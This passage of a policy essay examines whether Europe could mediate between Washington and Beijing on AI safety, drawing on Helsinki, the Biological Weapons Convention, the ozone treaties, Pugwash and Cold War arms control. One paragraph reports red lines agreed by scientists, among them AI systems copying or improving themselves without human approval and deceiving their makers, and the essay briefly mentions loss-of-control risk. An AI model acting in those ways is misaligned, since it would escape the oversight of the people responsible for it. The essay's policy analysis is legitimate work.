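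In Zartman and Touval's account, being an American ally is a small obstacle to mediating if the ally can influence Washington. Europe currently has little such influence. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) observes that the second Trump administration treats allies mainly as "export destinations". When the EU fined the social network X in December 2025, Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denounced the decision as an attack on American companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025). A regulator that fines American companies can still be useful to Beijing, but Washington is unlikely to choose it as a go-between.

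Europe does have something both powers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Brookings also lists optics and other production equipment. ASML might give The Hague or Brussels the kind of influence that Helmut Schmidt had over the American missiles in 1980. So far the Dutch government has sided with Washington by refusing to license sales of the most advanced machines to China. Brookings advises against using such products to apply pressure because the United States might retaliate.

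To Beijing, Europe can look like part of the American camp. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls the EU an "auxiliary enforcer" of American policy on China, because its trade deal with Trump commits it to buying American AI chips and keeping them from leaking to China. The EU also has its own quarrels with Beijing. It put tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024 and has sanctioned Chinese companies for helping Russia's war effort. In July 2025 it added two small Chinese banks to the sanctions list, and Beijing sanctioned two Lithuanian banks in return. European governments regard the war in Ukraine as a threat to their own security, so they are unlikely to drop the sanctions dispute for the sake of AI talks.

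Kerry Brown, a China specialist at King's College London, is more hopeful about AI itself. In *Europe is caught in a squeeze between the US and China*, Brown (2026) judges that Brussels and Beijing largely agree about its benefits and threats, and mentions China's concern about jobs. They agree mostly on managing AI as an ordinary technology. CERRE adds that EU members still disagree about how to treat China, so it is unclear who would speak for Europe.

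### Has anyone asked?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked a European government to mediate on AI, and there is no public record of either declining an offer. According to Brown, the United States, China and Europe have never held a three-way summit. He also recalls that after Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, visited China in January 2026, Trump called it "very dangerous" for Britain to do business with Beijing. Trump went there himself in May with a large technology delegation. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a Brussels Times commentary on the September summit, concludes that Europe "is not part of the conversation".

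In *Europe after the Failure of the US-China Summit* (2026), the Italian political scientist Nathalie Tocci rejects the idea that Europe is powerless. She points out that the May summit in Beijing settled nothing of substance, while Europe was keeping Ukraine supplied and signing trade agreements with India, Indonesia and others. Her examples show that Europeans can act without Washington when they have money, weapons or market access to offer, but none of them involves persuading two stronger rivals to accept a European broker.

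American officials may discourage anything that looks like a separate forum. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling governments that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Washington's expectations. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it. Its apparent target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover a European body that inspected both powers' models.

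Chinese media have been friendlier, but they call for partnership rather than mediation. *Why China and Europe Must Collaborate on AI* (彭, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, features a former deputy speaker of the Danish parliament who wants Europe and China to work together despite trade friction and talk of "decoupling". European officials may suspect an attempt to separate them from Washington, much as Lord Arran did when a Soviet attaché sought British mediation in 1962.

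In September, Digi24 reports, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, instead promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to pace the technology. The companies are easier to reach than the two governments, and several of their leaders had just asked for a slowdown. But Trump and Beijing had both rejected the idea, and a slowdown would be hard to sustain without at least one of them.

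## Can a broker succeed when the two sides do not share a fear?

The worries that Washington and Beijing share about AI have so far led only to promises that require little of either side. But governments have made agreements while wanting different things, or while disagreeing about whether a danger was real, so European brokers may not have to wait for a disaster to give both sides the same fear.

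### Borders for human contacts

At the Helsinki conference of 1973–75, the Soviet Union wanted Western governments to accept Europe's postwar borders. Western governments wanted divided families to reunite, journalists to work more freely and information to move between the blocs. The Final Act gave each side part of what it wanted. It called frontiers "inviolable" but, because West Germany insisted, allowed states to change them peacefully and by agreement.

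The neutral delegations helped settle one of the hardest clauses. Moscow wanted the chapter on human contacts to mention each country's own laws, which would have given it grounds to refuse almost any request. In July 1974 the neutrals proposed moving each country's right to make its own laws into the general principles, next to the duty to honour international obligations. The chapter on contacts would then refer only to the principles as a whole.

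Moscow gained recognition of Europe's borders as soon as the leaders signed at Helsinki, while the West had to wait to see how Soviet officials treated people. In 1976 a group of Soviet citizens began to report violations, and within a year the police had arrested its founder, Yuri Orlov. Still, the West could find out whether Moscow was keeping its word, because families who were refused visas could tell journalists. Helsinki only partly tests whether a broker can succeed without a shared fear, since both blocs hoped that settling the borders would make war less likely.

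### A ban on germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Disarmament talks had long treated these weapons together with chemical ones and made no progress. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports that Moscow objected, arguing that a treaty on biological weapons alone might speed up the race in chemical ones.

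Fear of a common disaster did not break the deadlock. In November 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons. In March 1971 Moscow dropped its objection. A British minister told the House of Commons that the Soviet government was now ready to negotiate on the basis Britain had advocated since 1968, as Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare* records.

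Britain had supplied the formula but lost control of the text. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, writes that private American–Soviet talks between April and August 1971 "gutted" the draft. The superpowers removed the explicit ban on using the weapons, every limit on research, and the UN secretary-general's role in investigating alleged breaches. No other Western government would co-sponsor the American version in August, although Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands supported a revised one seven weeks later. Sims thinks Nixon and Kissinger wanted almost any treaty finished quickly so that they could conclude the SALT agreements.

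A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the suspect might hold a veto. Alva Myrdal of Sweden led neutral and non-aligned countries in seeking a fact-finding stage that no veto could block. They failed, and when Sims wrote thirty years later, no government had used the complaint procedure.

The Soviet government was meanwhile violating the agreement. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to build a large programme on new genetic techniques to about the time of Nixon's renunciation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in an effort that broke the treaty for almost two decades. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, Moscow blamed contaminated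 meat. Washington did not believe this but could not send inspectors. Outsiders learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Soviet leaders may also have suspected the Americans of cheating. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas showing that Washington ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American work had never stopped. Inspectors could have corrected that belief, but only if Moscow had been willing to open its own laboratories in exchange.

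The Biological Weapons Convention changed almost nothing for the two superpowers, since Washington had already ended its biological weapons programme and Moscow never ended its own. But it established a rule that 143 states had accepted by 2001. Britain succeeded as a broker without a shared fear if success means a signed treaty, but failed if it means restraint by both rivals. The lack of inspections explains that failure at least as well as the lack of a shared fear.

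### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments disagreed about how seriously to take this. By 1986 the United States wanted to phase out nearly all CFCs, while the European Community, which had large producers in Britain and France, wanted only to cap production. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and would profit from a ban, much as Chinese analysts now suspect American proposals on AI safety.

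Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist who directed the UN Environment Programme, mediated the talks. In April 1987 his organisation brought scientists to Würzburg, in West Germany, to run the rival proposals through their computer models. The models' results differed less than the governments' positions, and they showed that a freeze would not prevent serious ozone loss. Tolba then met small groups of chief negotiators in private and proposed figures of his own, which they could discuss without conceding anything to each other. In September, in Montreal, the governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1999. They also agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside the treaty, which gave even governments unconcerned about ozone a commercial reason to join.

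British researchers had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet established the cause, and the negotiators in Montreal left the loss out of their calculations. Aircraft measurements in autumn 1987 tied it to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel reported thinning over the populated northern latitudes as well, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Margaret Thatcher, whose government had resisted deep cuts, hosted a conference on ozone in 1989. At London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000.

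China and India had stayed out. They planned to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and pointed out that rich countries had caused the damage. In London the rich countries promised a fund of 160 million dollars over three years, with another 80 million if China and India joined. The fund would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and a committee with equal numbers of rich and poor countries would control it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the invented example of two racing powers, a similar payment persuaded the less worried side to hold back, provided that somebody could check that it did.

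CFC emissions could be checked because the gases mix into the air, where monitoring stations can measure them. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. The next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell again.

Thomas Greminger's article, republished by GCSP, lists ozone among the shared threats that states with different world views have tackled together. That describes the 1990 London agreement better than the 1987 Montreal one. In Montreal, governments took a first step while they still disagreed, and they came to share the fear over the next three years.

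Tolba had advantages that a broker on AI would lack. Nobody thought refrigerants would decide which country led the world, so countries gave up little by restricting them. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that stops training larger models has no obvious replacement to sell. Tolba's case also differs from European mediation between outsiders, because he was not European and the European Community was one of the parties, the more reluctant one.

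### How American ideas reached Moscow

Zartman's theory explains how rivals behave once they both perceive a painful deadlock, but it explains less about how they come to perceive one. The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) addresses this question in *The emergence of cooperation*. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one depended on theories and models that experts supplied.

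In Adler's account, American physicists, economists and strategists, rather than an international group, first worked out the theory of arms control during the 1950s and 1960s. They belonged to several factions that disagreed about much else. The American government adopted some of their ideas as the basis for negotiations, the ideas spread to Soviet experts and officials, and the two governments wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Under Adler's strict definition, members of an epistemic community must share values, beliefs about causes, ways of testing knowledge and a policy goal.

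One member of the community, Jerome Wiesner, described how calculation had changed his mind. He had directed the staff of an official study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war, and he concluded that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as Moscow was prepared to match it.

The ABM Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. The experts argued that if one side could stop many of the other's missiles, the other would build more to get through. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack. Governments do not instinctively fear defensive weapons, so somebody had to persuade Moscow of the danger.

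The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, provided one place to do that by bringing together scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born British physicist, ran the organisation from London for its first sixteen years. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) found that the smaller groups that grew out of the large conferences did more to change policy than the conferences themselves, especially a US–Soviet study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig credits Pugwash and Doty's group with a radical change in Moscow's position on missile defence.

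There is good evidence that individual Soviet scientists changed their minds. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study, draws mainly on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. It reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who knew him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* reports that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to persuade their government.

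The link from the scientists to the Soviet leadership is much weaker. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, but there is very little direct evidence of what they told either man. In June 1967, after the scientists had been discussing the argument for three years, Robert McNamara put it to Kosygin in person at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it and argued that missile defence saved lives. Soviet officials later used the American reasoning, but they may have chosen language they knew would please Washington.

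Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement for its own sake, and they may have decided that their missile defences would never work. The case study considers this second possibility about as likely as Evangelista's view that many Soviet officials still believed in the technology. If they did, the scientists' arguments could have been decisive. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that networks like theirs had influence, though many observers consider that influence negligible. Pugwash is also famous because people think it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often unofficial talks achieve anything.

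In this case the scientists carried an existing American argument to Moscow rather than devising a compromise. Rotblat helped by keeping people meeting long enough to trust each other's motives. A European might do the same today if the experts had as much access to their leaders as some Soviet scientists had. Like the Palme Commission later, Pugwash probably helped most when a government already had other reasons to want a proposal.

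### Scientists talking about AI

Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Of these, the International Dialogues on AI Safety most closely resembles Pugwash. Its participants include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of things that no AI system should do, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to make weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its makers.

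The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, published sixteen months later, draws red lines for several of the same dangers. The similarity suggests that these meetings spread a common vocabulary, but Western companies had listed similar dangers in their own safety policies, so Chinese researchers could have borrowed the list without attending any dialogue. Developers are also free to ignore the framework, so it falls short of a change in government policy.

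The International AI Safety Report is more formal. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025 under Bengio's direction. About a hundred experts contributed, and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report describes evidence and leaves policy to governments. It reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. This was accurate, but it could not alarm anyone who was not already worried. Two weeks later, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

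There is no public evidence that these dialogues or reports changed Washington's position. The Trump administration's June 2026 order on advanced models followed the alarm over Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which any official could understand without a theory of AI. In Beijing, official language has moved towards that of the scientists since 2024, and some of them advise the government. But outsiders cannot tell whether those scientists would have given the same advice without meeting foreigners. The dialogues may have influenced the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Washington had already adopted that position, so any change was on the Chinese side, and Beijing has not said what caused it.

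In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024), Eoin McNamara points out that nuclear scientists in the Cold War worked mainly for governments, whereas many AI experts are close to companies with money at stake. Experts whose companies would gain or lose from a rule will find it harder to convince a rival government that they want to protect everybody.

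People who have negotiated with Beijing are less hopeful about official AI talks than those who attend unofficial ones. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked both groups to rate twelve possible topics for the official talks. Everyone thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel polled few people, mostly his own professional contacts, and the seven former officials were all American. Still, the gap suggests that experts who get on well with each other can overestimate what their governments will accept.

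When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the best topics were misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Neither government would gain from the dangers that most of these topics address.

### Going first

Eoin McNamara suggests that one power could also make the first move without an agreement. He borrows Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), a Cold War method that the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in the early 1960s. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind. If the rival does, the government offers a larger one. It keeps enough strength throughout to protect itself if the rival takes advantage.

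Osgood's method has a mixed record. Kennedy's June 1963 promise on atmospheric nuclear tests helped to produce a treaty within two months. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but ran a secret weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and resumed them a year and a half later because Washington had not joined him. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev made a similar announcement eight days later. By then both men feared that Soviet weapons might fall into the wrong hands as the country broke up, so a shared fear lay behind the method's clearest success since 1963.

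McNamara thinks the EU "might be the most likely" of the AI powers to try this, because it cares less about military advantage than the United States, China or Russia, and because it is behind and a slower race would help it keep up. But Europe's lag is also the main objection. When Kennedy stopped testing, he held back something that worried Moscow. If European companies stopped training their largest models, neither Washington nor Beijing would be any safer, and both might suspect that Europe wanted to slow them down.

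The AI Act is not a step of this kind either, because its strictest duties fall mostly on American companies. A European concession would have to give the rivals something they could use. For example, a European government could let American and Chinese engineers use one of its large computing centres to test the inspection tools that CFG wants Europe to develop. Both powers would learn whether the tools worked, and neither would have to expose its own machines first.

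### Routes for a European broker

Tolba's use of the Würzburg meeting is the method that depends least on trust. A European government could invite American and Chinese laboratories to run the same tests on the same models and publish where their results differ. Open-weight models would be the easiest to start with, because both sides can already download them and nobody would have to reveal a secret. Britain's AI Security Institute has the necessary experience. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would need some secrecy, since a detailed list of what it gets right could assist a terrorist. Joint testing requires no verification because nobody promises anything, and the results might still make one government more worried.

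A broker could also do what Britain did in 1968 and separate the easiest subject from the rest. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the American Action Plan already favours, is a good candidate, because criminals and terrorists threaten both countries. Compliance is also unusually easy to test, since an inspector can place a suspicious order and see whether the supplier ships it. Screening would leave private groups fewer opportunities, but it would not reveal a secret state laboratory, and the Soviet case shows how large such a laboratory can become.

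Trading concessions on different aims, as at Helsinki, is harder. Beijing wants advanced chips, and Washington wants China to restrain dangerous models and stop copying American ones. A neutral broker's draft could link the two, but Washington has kept chips out of the AI talks and Europe cannot grant American export licences. The exchange would also be uneven, because Washington could release chips in instalments and stop at any time, while China would exercise restraint inside data centres that Americans cannot see.

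The same problem affects any limit on how large a model either country may train. A payment like the ozone fund's could persuade a less worried government to accept a limit, but inspectors have no equivalent of the air measurements that traced the banned CFC to eastern China in 2019. Until they have tools that both governments trust, the government that was paid could take the money and go on training models above the limit. Europe's money would be better spent on poorer countries, for instance to help their laboratories screen DNA orders or secure their computers, where inspectors could see the results.

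Promises about intentions are even weaker. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies compete. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge the purpose of a theft. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions has a similar weakness, and better wording from a European government would not remove it.
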